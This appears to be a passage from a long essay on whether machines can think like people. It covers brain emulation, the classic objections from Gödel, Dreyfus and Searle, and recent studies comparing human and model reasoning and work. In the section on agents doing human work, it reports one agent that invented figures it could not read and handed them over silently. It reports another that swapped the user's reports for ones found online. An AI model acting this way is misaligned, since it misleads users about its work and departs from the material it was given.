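For a human brain, the photographs alone would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or at least two billion one-terabyte drives, though compression could reduce this greatly. Tracing and checking are also expensive. The total cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm diagram to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. Even at $100 each, mapping 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a young fish's.

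Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons would take 1 to 2 terabytes of memory and an amount of calculation that a single modern AI chip can handle. At the same memory per neuron, a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, the combined memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 chips with 288 gigabytes each. Large AI data centres have far more chips than that. Moving data between the chips fast enough would be harder, and nobody knows whether such simple neurons would be good enough.

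The most serious difficulty is recording a living brain. Researchers can take years to image preserved tissue, but physical limits will probably keep them from recording every neuron in a living mammal for the foreseeable future. They would have to learn from small animals how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably even for a worm, and then apply this knowledge to a scanned human brain.

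Progress on brain emulation may be slow partly because few people work on it directly, fewer than 500 worldwide by Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate. AI could speed it up, and recent tracing software has already cut some important kinds of error at least tenfold. The evidence is compatible with Chalmers's timescale of "within centuries", but it does not support a forecast of human emulation in the next few years.

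### The argument from evolution

Chalmers's second argument starts from evolution, which produced human-level intelligence without foresight. People have foresight, so they should be able to produce such intelligence too, and much faster. This argument doesn't depend on copying a brain.

One reply is that evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky. Anyone who asks how hard intelligence is to evolve must live on a planet where it did, even if that happened on only one planet in a trillion. Our existence is therefore poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Crows and octopuses are better evidence, because they solve problems well and their ancestors separated from ours long before any of the three lineages had a large brain. This suggests that some kinds of intelligence are not especially hard to evolve once animals have nervous systems. But neither group developed language or science,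 so the step to human-like intelligence could still have been a rare accident.

Another reply is that people could know evolution works and still lack the resources to repeat it, since it took hundreds of millions of years and enormous numbers of animals. Chalmers expected intelligence to greatly reduce the resources the search needs, and mentioned machine learning as one route alongside emulation and artificial evolution. He doubted that anyone would succeed by writing the whole program by hand. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

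This argument concerns only human-level performance. Natural selection acts on what animals manage to do, and the argument does not require a machine to do those things the way animals do. It also leaves open whether the machine would have experience.

### Turing's replies and Gödel's theorem

In his 1950 paper, Turing answered nine objections to thinking machines, several of which have since returned in more elaborate forms. One came from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer could only do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing replied that machines often surprised him, because people don't see all the consequences of their own instructions. He added that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what was happening inside it. The same is often true of today's developers. Nobody at OpenAI knew how to order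 a machine, step by step, to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. Lovelace's objection is about what machines can do, and it now has very little force.

Turing also discussed what he called the mathematical objection. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which consist of fixed axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. Suppose a formal system F includes ordinary arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". He also showed that if F proved G, it would prove a contradiction. Since F is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true.

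In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a human mind is not a machine. Any computer that produces mathematical truths, he reasoned, is equivalent to some formal system, so there is a sentence G that it cannot prove. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true, and can therefore do something that the computer cannot.

The best reply is that the person has not proved G either. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To go further, the person would have to know that F is consistent, and it would be extremely hard to know this about a system complicated enough to match a human mathematician. Good mathematicians have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to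 him showing that it contained a contradiction.

Turing replied that nobody had proved that people are free from such limits. Someone might outdo one machine, but not all machines at once, because another machine could always be cleverer. People also seem to have similar limits. Lucas could not consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", though anyone else can see that it is true. Mathematicians also make mistakes and correct them. A machine that worked the same way could print false statements as well as true ones, so its complete output would not be the consistent system that Lucas's argument requires.

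The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. He proposed that mathematical insight depends on quantum processes in the brain that no ordinary computer can carry out. Chalmers replies that Penrose still describes a physical mechanism. If the brain uses such processes, engineers could in principle build a device that uses them too. Penrose's view would then rule out ordinary computers but not thinking machines in general.

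If Lucas or Penrose were right, there would be a limit to the mathematics computers could do, and no computer could do mathematics the way people do. Neither has identified a theorem that human mathematicians can prove and a computer never could. The argument is about mathematical ability rather than conscious experience, although Penrose believes that mathematical understanding requires consciousness.

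### Dreyfus and embodied skill

When the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, much AI research consisted of writing facts and rules for a computer to follow. Dreyfus thought this approach was based on a mistaken view of skill. A learner driver may follow a rule about what speed to change gear at, but an experienced driver feels when to change and may be unable to state any rule. Rules also need interpretation, and if interpreting them takes further rules, the process never ends. In Dreyfus's view, people avoid this problem because they have bodies and needs and are already involved in a situation where some things matter to them.

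Turing had dealt with a simpler version, which he called the argument from informality of behaviour. No list of instructions can tell a driver what to do in every case, such as when a faulty traffic light shows red and green together. Turing agreed, but distinguished rules of conduct, such as "stop if you see red lights", from laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". A person's body may always obey such laws even if the person has no complete set of rules to follow. A machine could simulate those laws without having a rule of conduct for every case.

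Chalmers makes much the same reply to Dreyfus, who accepted that the brain might be another kind of mechanism, such as a network of simple connected units. Language models are broadly networks of this kind, and nobody writes rules of grammar or common sense for them. Dreyfus's criticism of the older research has held up well, but it is much less effective against machines that learn from examples.

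Current models do a great deal of skilled work without a body, which counts against the view that all intelligence depends on having one. They are much weaker at physical tasks such as making coffee. This could be because physical skill needs a body to learn with, or because developers have far more text than recordings of people making coffee.

Dreyfus's best arguments are about whether machines think the way people do, and they are a poor guide to how well machines perform. He argued that strong chess players see what matters on the board without working through long lists of moves. He was sceptical about chess programs, though he lost a game to one in 1967. Thirty years later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion by examining about 200 million positions a second. Even if Dreyfus was right about how grandmasters think, a machine could win by a different method.

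### Searle's Chinese room

In a 1980 paper, John Searle accepted that the brain is a machine and that some machines can therefore think, but he denied that running the right program could ever be enough. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in Chinese writing, which he cannot read. He uses the book to choose which symbols to send back, going only by their shapes. The rules are so good that the people outside take his answers for those of a native speaker, yet he still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program doesn't understand Chinese either, because it too works only with the form of the symbols, and form alone doesn't give them meaning.

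The usual reply to Searle is that the whole system of man, rules and notes might understand Chinese even if the man does not. Nobody expects a single neuron to understand Chinese either. Searle answered that if he memorised the rule book and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and would still not understand. His critics reply that the memorised program might amount to a second mind in the same head, with knowledge that Searle could not access. Both sides rely on intuitions about a case that could never happen, because a person working by hand would take an absurdly long time to produce one good answer.

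Searle also considered a program that simulates the neurons of a Chinese speaker, which makes his argument relevant to brain emulation. He imagined a man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, with one pipe for every connection in the speaker's brain, and concluded that this system would not understand Chinese either. Chalmers disagrees, holding that a system that duplicates a person's internal computational structure as well as their outputs would also duplicate the important inner aspects of the mind.

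In earlier work, Chalmers supported this view with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond in exactly the same way, so the person's behaviour never changes. If the final machine has no experience, then experience must either vanish when one particular neuron is replaced or fade gradually while the person keeps insisting that everything feels normal. Chalmers finds both possibilities much harder to believe than the idea that experience continues. The argument is persuasive for an emulation, but it doesn't directly apply to language models, because they were never copies of a brain's structure.

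In 1981, Ned Block gave an example of why structure might matter. He described a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of up to an hour and looks up its next line. The table would be too large to fit in a universe the size of ours, but the machine would talk like an intelligent person while doing almost no thinking. Unlike Searle's example, Block's is directly about process, because it shows that performance alone doesn't reveal how a system gets its results.

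Searle's Chinese room argument assumes that the room's answers are perfect, so it cannot show that a computer will fail at any task. It concerns understanding, which Searle later tied closely to consciousness, so it bears on whether a machine could have experiences. A company could accept the whole argument and still replace its translators with a machine. A machine that lacked understanding in Searle's sense could also do as much harm as one that had it.

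### The claim that learning human behaviour is intractable

A more recent objection comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024). In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, but say they have proved that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. A problem is intractable when the work needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no realistic computer could handle large cases. They conclude that any AI systems built in the near future will be "at best decoys".

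The proof imagines an engineer who receives examples of human behaviour, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it. From these examples, the engineer must find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, that behaves like a person slightly more often than random guessing would:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that would count as human in s. If 10 behaviours out of 1,000 would count, a random guess is right 1% of the time, and the program must beat 1% by a margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as n, the size of the situation's description, increases, but not too quickly. The engineer doesn't have to succeed every time. The proof is meant to show that the task is intractable even under these generous conditions.

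The argument connects this task to another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, which computer scientists have good reason to think intractable. In that problem, someone supplies strings of ones and zeros, each labelled yes or no, and promises that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to decide which is true. Suppose the engineer had a fast method for learning from any examples. One could give it the strings and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat a coin toss, the first case would hold, and otherwise the second. The fast method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so if that problem is intractable, no such method can exist.

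Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points to the words "any examples whatever". The proof concerns a method that can learn from every source of examples a computer could efficiently generate, but engineers only need one that can learn from human behaviour, which is a single, highly structured source. A record of human chess games, for instance, contains almost no illegal moves. The proof shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s, but it doesn't show that no fast method can learn human behaviour.

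Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would rule out tasks that computers can plainly learn. The mathematics is not specific to people, so one could replace human behaviour with photographs and the task with saying whether each photograph is darker or lighter than a middle grey. The proof would then show that a computer cannot learn to tell dark pictures from light ones.

A defender might try to repair the proof by finding human behaviour that is unlearnable and also matters. Some behaviour is unlearnable but doesn't matter here. If someone encrypts messages with a secret random key, no method can learn to predict the encrypted text, but nobody needs a machine to do that, and people can't do it for one another either. People can carry out long, complicated procedures, but they usually need pen and paper, and learning becomes easier when the examples include the intermediate steps. Learning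 methods also have built-in assumptions that suit some problems better than others. For example, one type of neural network learns to recognise images easily because its design fits the structure of natural pictures. A complete proof would have to show that no practical set of assumptions fits human behaviour.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, but there is practical evidence that much of it is. Language models predict the next token of human writing far better than chance, and GPT-4.5 passed a version of Turing's test. A defender could correctly answer that intractability concerns how difficulty grows as situations become more complicated, so success with ordinary text proves nothing about the general case. But this also weakens the original conclusion, because if machines can learn human behaviour in the situations people meet, the difficulty of learning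 it in ever more complicated ones is no reason to call those machines decoys.

Even a repaired proof would apply only to imitating people after learning from examples of their behaviour. It would not apply directly to an emulation made by scanning a brain. Nor would it rule out a machine that does human work better than people do, because such a machine needn't copy their behaviour. A good imitation would sometimes have to get sums wrong, like Turing's imagined respondent. The proof doesn't cover human-like process, since A can be any program of the permitted length, and it doesn't cover experience either.

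*Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the original proof, has since published the rebuttal. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) finds that many other arguments against language models are also about what a machine can learn from a feasible amount of data, even when they appear to be about what is impossible in principle.

The 2026 paper also applies the evolution argument to claims of intractability. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language. If no physical process could do this in a feasible amount of time, then either computer scientists are wrong about which problems are intractable or something extremely unlikely happened here. Critics can again reply that it was luck, but then they have to believe in an enormous coincidence. They can also reply that intractability describes how difficulty grows as a problem gets larger,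 and that one species on one planet is a single case. But if they treat human intelligence as a single manageable case, they give up the main reason for thinking that engineers cannot manage it too.

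## How closely today's systems resemble human thinking

Researchers can test directly how much existing systems resemble people, which arguments about what is possible in principle don't settle. They can look for three kinds of likeness. A machine may give the same answers as people, including the same wrong ones. It may need more effort on problems people find harder. Or it may reach its answers by the same method.

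Being human-like is a matter of process, so the most direct evidence for it is a similar method. Matching answers and matching effort are only clues, because different methods can produce both. For example, suppose two people multiply 48 by 25. One does long multiplication on paper, while the other sees that 25 is a quarter of 100 and takes a quarter of 4,800. Both get 1,200, and both would take longer to multiply 4,837 by 25.

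### Answers and mistakes

Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023) reports that early language models made more mistakes of this kind as they grew, but that ChatGPT mostly avoided them. A similarity to human thinking can therefore disappear when models improve.

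Other human weaknesses have lasted longer in AI systems. People tend to accept the option a form has already ticked, and *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (2026) reports that AI agents are swayed by such nudges too. The strongest models could resist them about as well as people, but only when they reasoned for longer. For GPT-5, even a low level of reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much as the minimal setting.

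Models and people also tend to fail on the same items. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, used 160 short puzzles that give the beginning and end of a story and two possible explanations of what happened between them. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later the performers have to pretend that something was part of the act. The intended answer is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, and the other option is that Alec jumped up in front of everyone. The 120 participants chose the intended answer 78.8% of the time overall. They scored 82.5% on the puzzles that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing, on those it got wrong.

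Arthur takes this as a sign that the models work through the stories instead of recalling answers from their training data. But if most people and most models reject the official answer to a puzzle, that answer may be doubtful, which could explain some of the agreement.

Agreement is weaker on what counts as common sense. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2026) compares ratings of many statements by their correlation, where 1 means two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. When the researchers split 2,046 people into two random halves, the halves' ratings had a correlation of 0.60. The three best models' ratings had correlations of only 0.41 to 0.43 with people's, although all three models were already old.

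*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, the most ambitious attempt to reproduce human choices. The researchers further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people had made more than ten million choices. They held back the data from a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur predicted those participants' choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments compared. It assigned a geometric average probability of about 64% to the option a person chose, against 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. It also predicted choices well when the experiments were changed, for example by replacing spaceships with magic carpets in the story, or by offering three options instead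 of the two in the training data.

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at Bristol, and his colleagues then ran their own tests and found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's (University of Bristol, *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*). In one test, Centaur repeated 256 digits without a mistake (Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, 2026, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*), while most people manage about seven.

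A system can apparently learn to predict people's choices without having the limits that help to produce them. Binz and colleagues see Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Centaur: A model without a theory* disputes this but accepts that the collection of experiments is valuable. The digit test supports the critics on method, but Centaur still succeeded at predicting choices in the experiments where Binz and colleagues tested it.

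### Patterns of effort

Developers train a reasoning model to write out its reasoning before it answers, largely by rewarding correct answers. The amount it writes varies by problem. Andrea de Varda and Evelina Fedorenko of MIT, with three colleagues, asked whether these models write more on problems that take people longer. Their study, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, appeared in the journal *PNAS* in November 2025.

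The researchers gave people and models the same problems, of seven types, including arithmetic, intuitive reasoning and ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains that they timed people to the millisecond but counted the models' tokens, because how long a model takes depends heavily on its hardware.

Within each type, the problems that took people longer also tended to make the models write more. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.57 for DeepSeek-R1, so one measure accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. Across the seven types, the correlation was 0.97. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and the grid puzzles took the most of both. The higher figure is weaker evidence of human-like thinking than it looks, because it rests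 on only seven averages and a system could need more tokens for grid puzzles than for arithmetic without thinking like a person.

Nobody designed the models to match people in this way. Fedorenko found the convergence striking because, she said, the people who build the models "don't care if they do it like humans".

Arthur's story puzzles are a harder test, because their form doesn't show which ones are difficult. After adjusting for text length, the correlation between the number of tokens a model used and the time people took ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. But DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, had a correlation of 0.20 when prompted to think step by step. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a correlation of 0.33, and the study was too small to show that the difference was real. Training in reasoning may therefore explain less of the match between models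 and people than it seems to.

The match no longer holds when successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle are compared. Han-yu Wang, in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), reanalysed the MIT group's data on grid puzzles. People spent roughly a quarter longer on successful attempts than on failed ones, whereas the models' correct attempts were roughly a quarter shorter than their wrong ones. As the title suggests, people who fail have often given up, while a model that is not making progress tends to keep writing.

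Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the figure for models compares models that solved a puzzle with models that didn't. The pattern also varies by task. On one set of reasoning problems, models wrote more and people took longer when they were right, though each model made only five to eight mistakes there. But *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports a result similar to Wang's main one for questions about what other people believe. The models' errors clustered among their longest responses, most clearly on the hardest set of questions.

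Both findings can be true. Hard puzzles take both people and models longer on average, even if a long attempt suggests that a person will succeed but a model will fail.

### Computation or wordiness

Writing more always involves more computation. The dispute is about whether the extra computation helps to solve the problem.

Vankov and colleagues varied how much reasoning GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote on six of the MIT group's tasks, and in one condition removed the written reasoning completely. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six. In a sample of twelve sums, the model also wrote about as much for one-digit sums as for two-digit sums, which take people longer. Vankov and colleagues suggest that the models' training data paired harder problems with longer solutions, so the models may simply have learned to write more about problems that look hard.

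Hu and Wang varied the reasoning budget, running GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on six tasks at low, medium and high effort. Across tasks, the correlation with people's times was about 0.89 at every setting. Within tasks, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 depending on the model and the task, but hardly changed with the setting.

This is weaker evidence of a stable match than it sounds, because the setting hardly changed how much the models wrote and made almost no difference on arithmetic. The statistical tests for an effect of the setting were also inconclusive. Hu and Wang think the setting works as an upper limit, and that training has already fixed how much a model will write about each problem.

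Their results on arithmetic are more informative. People are slower at sums that involve carrying, such as 27 + 15, when the numbers are written in digits, but not clearly slower when they are written in words. GPT-OSS-120B showed much the same pattern in the number of tokens it wrote. In 47 of 48 comparisons between easier and harder sums, the models wrote more on the harder ones. General wordiness would not produce such a detailed match, but a habit learned from worked solutions might, since a written solution also needs an extra step for carrying.

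In another experiment, Hu and other colleagues tested smaller models that had learned to reason by copying the written reasoning of larger ones. The smaller models still wrote at length, but their average correlation with people's times was only 0.34, against 0.64 for the models they had copied. This counts against the idea that imitating long solutions is enough, because the smaller models should then have matched people's times about as closely as the larger ones.

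The length of a model's reasoning therefore probably gives some indication of how hard the problem is, even though much of the text is unnecessary. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that R1 uses more tokens on complex tasks but still uses more than it needs on some simple questions. Length can't indicate difficulty when a model solves a problem without any written reasoning.

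None of this would show that people and models solve problems in the same way. Another critic, Marin Dujmović, compared people and reasoning models to a bird and a car, whose performance might be correlated although they work differently. De Varda and colleagues replied that their claim is about how much thinking a problem takes, not how that thinking works. They also think that a model's written reasoning is a poor guide to how it works, because it often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right.

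### How people and agents do the same job

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) used recordings to compare how 48 people and four agents worked on 16 tasks, such as checking attendance records, predicting share prices and designing a company's web page. The tasks drew on five skills: data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The researchers estimate that these skills are involved in 71.9% of the daily work activities in 287 American occupations that use computers.

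Three qualified freelancers were hired for each task and could use any software they liked. The AI agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, one running GPT-4o and the other Claude Sonnet 4.

A tool recorded the freelancers' key presses and mouse clicks, along with screenshots, and the researchers collected the same kind of record from the agents. Software then split each recording wherever the screen changed sharply. A language model merged the pieces that belonged together and labelled each step with its purpose. The researchers could then match a person's steps with an agent's.

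At this level, people and agents shared 83% of their steps, nearly always in the same order. But much of this similarity comes from the task itself, since nobody can make a chart before opening the data. At a finer level of detail, the agents' work matched 34.9% of the steps of people who wrote programs and only 7.1% of the steps of people who didn't.

Agents wrote programs for nearly everything, with a program-use rate of 93.8%. They did so even for slides and logos, which people made with visual tools such as PowerPoint that showed the result as they worked. For the web page, one agent wrote HTML and another used a basic library for drawing images.

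The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's, and some of their failures were unlike a person's. One task involved copying figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet, which people found trivial. An agent that couldn't read the images made up plausible figures and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. In another case, an agent had trouble reading the company reports the user had supplied, so it searched the web for reports and used those instead. Someone used to checking people's spreadsheets would look for misread digits or missing bills, and might not think to check whether all the numbers were invented.

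The agent failed with the bills partly because of the method it used. When the researchers gave it a person's recorded workflow, it looked at the bills one at a time and completed the task correctly.

People also did useful things nobody had asked for. Two of the three who designed the web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while every agent's version worked only on laptops.

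The agents took 88.6% less time than people across all the tasks. Because an agent that gives up early also finishes quickly, Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison using only tasks that both agents and people had completed successfully. The agents still took 88.3% less time. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. These averages include failed attempts but exclude the cost of checking the work.

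About a quarter of the freelancers' workflows involved AI tools. Freelancers who used AI for particular steps worked much like those who used none, but were 24.3% faster. Those who gave AI the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and correct its work. They may also have been less skilled, since the researchers didn't decide who would use AI. Dividing the work by ability gave a better result in one data-analysis task that Manus had failed. A person found the right files, Manus did the analysis, and the job took 68.7% less time than the person needed alone.

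These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are far more capable, so the success rates, times and costs are out of date. The preference for programs may last longer, because programs suit a system that works mainly in text. METR's results on visual computer use are consistent with this.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

A person's method also includes how they learn. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used data from 32 people who had learned simple video games in a brain scanner. As in ARC-AGI-3, the players had to discover the rules for themselves. The researchers gave eight reasoning models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families the same games as text, with objects named only by colour. The models also received some general hints about games of this kind.

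When the reasoning models won a level, they had usually taken about as many steps as people had. Older game-playing programs, which learn by adjusting their parameters over many attempts, needed vastly more experience. The reasoning models instead built their knowledge of each game in the text of the conversation. In one run by a DeepSeek model, the written reasoning was longest at the start of an attempt and when something new happened, and became shorter as play became routine.

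The models behaved less like people after the first win. People needed a median of 32 steps to win the same level again, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, including the detours, even when they had already written down a shorter one. The larger Qwen models did this less, and the DeepSeek models rarely did it.

The models also solved fewer levels, between 11% and 65% compared with 75% for people. The similarity in learning speed applies only to levels that a model won, because the other levels have no first win to count.

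Botos and colleagues also used the brain scans to compare players with models. They showed the models each moment of a person's game, recorded the activity inside the network and used it to predict activity in that person's brain. These predictions were roughly ten times as good as those from older game-playing programs, but still weak. In the brain's visual areas, the strongest models reached correlations of about 0.07 to 0.10, while the best of the older programs stayed below 0.015. Brain scans are noisy, and studies of people listening to stories have produced correlations in a similar range.

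The match seems to come from how the models represent the current state of the game, not how they plan. The researchers took their measurements before the models had begun to reason or choose a move, and the match barely changed when the history of the game was cut to a tenth of its length or the general hints were left out. A person and a model may therefore both register where the key is and what is chasing the player, but decide on the next move in different ways. The model whose activity best predicted the brain scans, a medium-sized Qwen, was not among the three that solved the most levels.

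## Why the form of machine intelligence is hard to predict

Today's models resemble people in some ways and differ from them in others, and hardly anyone forecast this mixture. People can try to predict when machines will gain an ability, what kind of system will have it, or what that system will do, and they can be right about one of these but badly wrong about another.

In computer chess, people misjudged both when a program would beat the best players and what kind of system it would be. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in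 1997, could only play chess. Its programmers knew what kind of system they had built, but they couldn't predict its next move.

Predicting the form of machine intelligence means predicting what kind of system it will be. The best-known argument that AI is unpredictable is about how AI behaves, so it supports weaker conclusions about form than people often draw from it.

### Predicting a smarter mind

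Vinge first met the problem as a fiction writer. He once tried to write about a person with greatly increased intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected the story, telling him, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Writers can easily make a character stronger or richer than they are, but they have to think of the character's clever ideas themselves. In his 1993 essay, Vinge applied the same reasoning to forecasting and argued that our models of the world will stop working once minds greater than ours drive events.

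Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work that covers AI alignment, states the argument more exactly. Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play those moves and be at least as good at chess as Deep Blue. Anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue therefore cannot predict all its moves. The argument applies only where perfect play is out of reach. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the game.

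Vinge was more specific about when superhuman intelligence would arrive than about what form it would take. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030, basing this mainly on the steady improvement of hardware. He thought it could come from intelligent computers, large networks that might "wake up", close links between people and computers, or biological improvements to the brain.

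In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) accepts that we can't predict a smarter mind's actions but argues that we can often predict their result. He imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident the car will reach the airport because he knows his friend wants to get him there and is able to.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* develops this with an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue. An amateur assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue could make, and RandomBlue picks its own moves at random using the amateur's probabilities. The amateur's forecast in any position is the same for both programs, but the amateur should expect to lose to Deep Blue and has a good chance against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a surprising move, it has probably found something the amateur missed, while a surprising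 move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The amateur can predict how the game against Deep Blue will end because they know what its calculations aim at and how good they are.

This kind of prediction needs a known goal and a reliably capable system. Deep Blue's programmers chose its goal directly, but developers of a language model choose only its training and may be wrong about what it has learned to do. In the study by Wang and colleagues, an agent given the job of copying figures from bills invented them, which someone who knew only its job would not have expected. Roman Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) presents the unpredictability of smarter systems as an impossibility result, but the result concerns their specific actions and does not rule out predicting outcomes.

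Surprising behaviour does not show that a system is more intelligent than people. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a system might be less competent than a person overall and still surprise people by searching options they find hard to consider. This describes many current systems better than Vinge's argument does.

The argument is also weaker for a mind that is merely faster. A reader of Arbital's entry objected that a person with enough paper could predict Deep Blue's exact move by working through its calculations by hand. But someone who checked one position a second without sleeping would need more than six years to reproduce one second of Deep Blue's play. People therefore can't predict its moves because they lack the time, not because they can't follow its thinking.

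The same is true of a fast emulation. If someone ran an emulation of a lawyer at a hundred times normal speed, the best way to predict its opinion on a case would be to give the original lawyer the same papers and wait. That answer would usually come too late to be useful, but other lawyers could make a reasonable guess at once. Vinge made such a guess about his own fast-thinking prisoner. He expected it to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at a million times human speed is tens of thousands of years for the prisoner. He based this on his knowledge of human minds, but the guess is shaky because nobody has seen a human mind think for even two hundred years.

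### Past guesses about the kind of system

In 1955 four researchers proposed the summer project at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and form abstractions. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes this as probably the most reliable forecast available at the time. The organisers included a designer of IBM computers and the founder of information theory, and they had divided the problem into sensible parts. Computers could already do calculations that otherwise required skilled people, so nobody had a strong reason to expect ordinary English to be harder. Ordinary English turned out to be far harder, and Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, foresaw the difficulties better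 than the organisers did.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts but could not see and move as well as a one-year-old. This observation is known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that perception and movement feel effortless because evolution had improved them over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and people aren't very good at it. On this account, how hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to how much computation it needs.

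The paradox has not held up as a general rule. Chatting, understanding a joke and describing a photograph also feel effortless, and computers were bad at all three for decades. Language models can now do them, yet robots still can't reliably tidy an ordinary kitchen. The supply of training examples may explain this better than evolution does, since the internet is full of conversations and captioned photographs but has few records of the forces a hand applies to a wet plate.

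Robots are improving too. Google DeepMind's announcement *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) reports that a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept in a factory, where the same parts keep arriving in much the same places, and a home is much less orderly. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, describes a test in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid on ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes.

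A general-purpose model that can control a body at all counts heavily against the strong version of the paradox, which held that such skills would be out of reach. But GPT-6.2 Astra also gets a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games when it can keep its reasoning, so a large gap between reasoning and movement remains. To measure the gap properly, researchers would have to let people control the same simulated body through the same commands, because they might find it awkward too.

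In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson described a society of emulated people in detail, assuming they would arrive before any other human-level AI. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their specialities had come in twenty years, and they typically said 5% to 10% of the way to human ability. At that rate, the rest would take centuries. Emulation seemed to need only better scanners, better models of cells and cheaper computers, all of which were improving. Ten years after the book was published, language models do a great deal of paid work, and no emulation reproduces everything a roundworm does.

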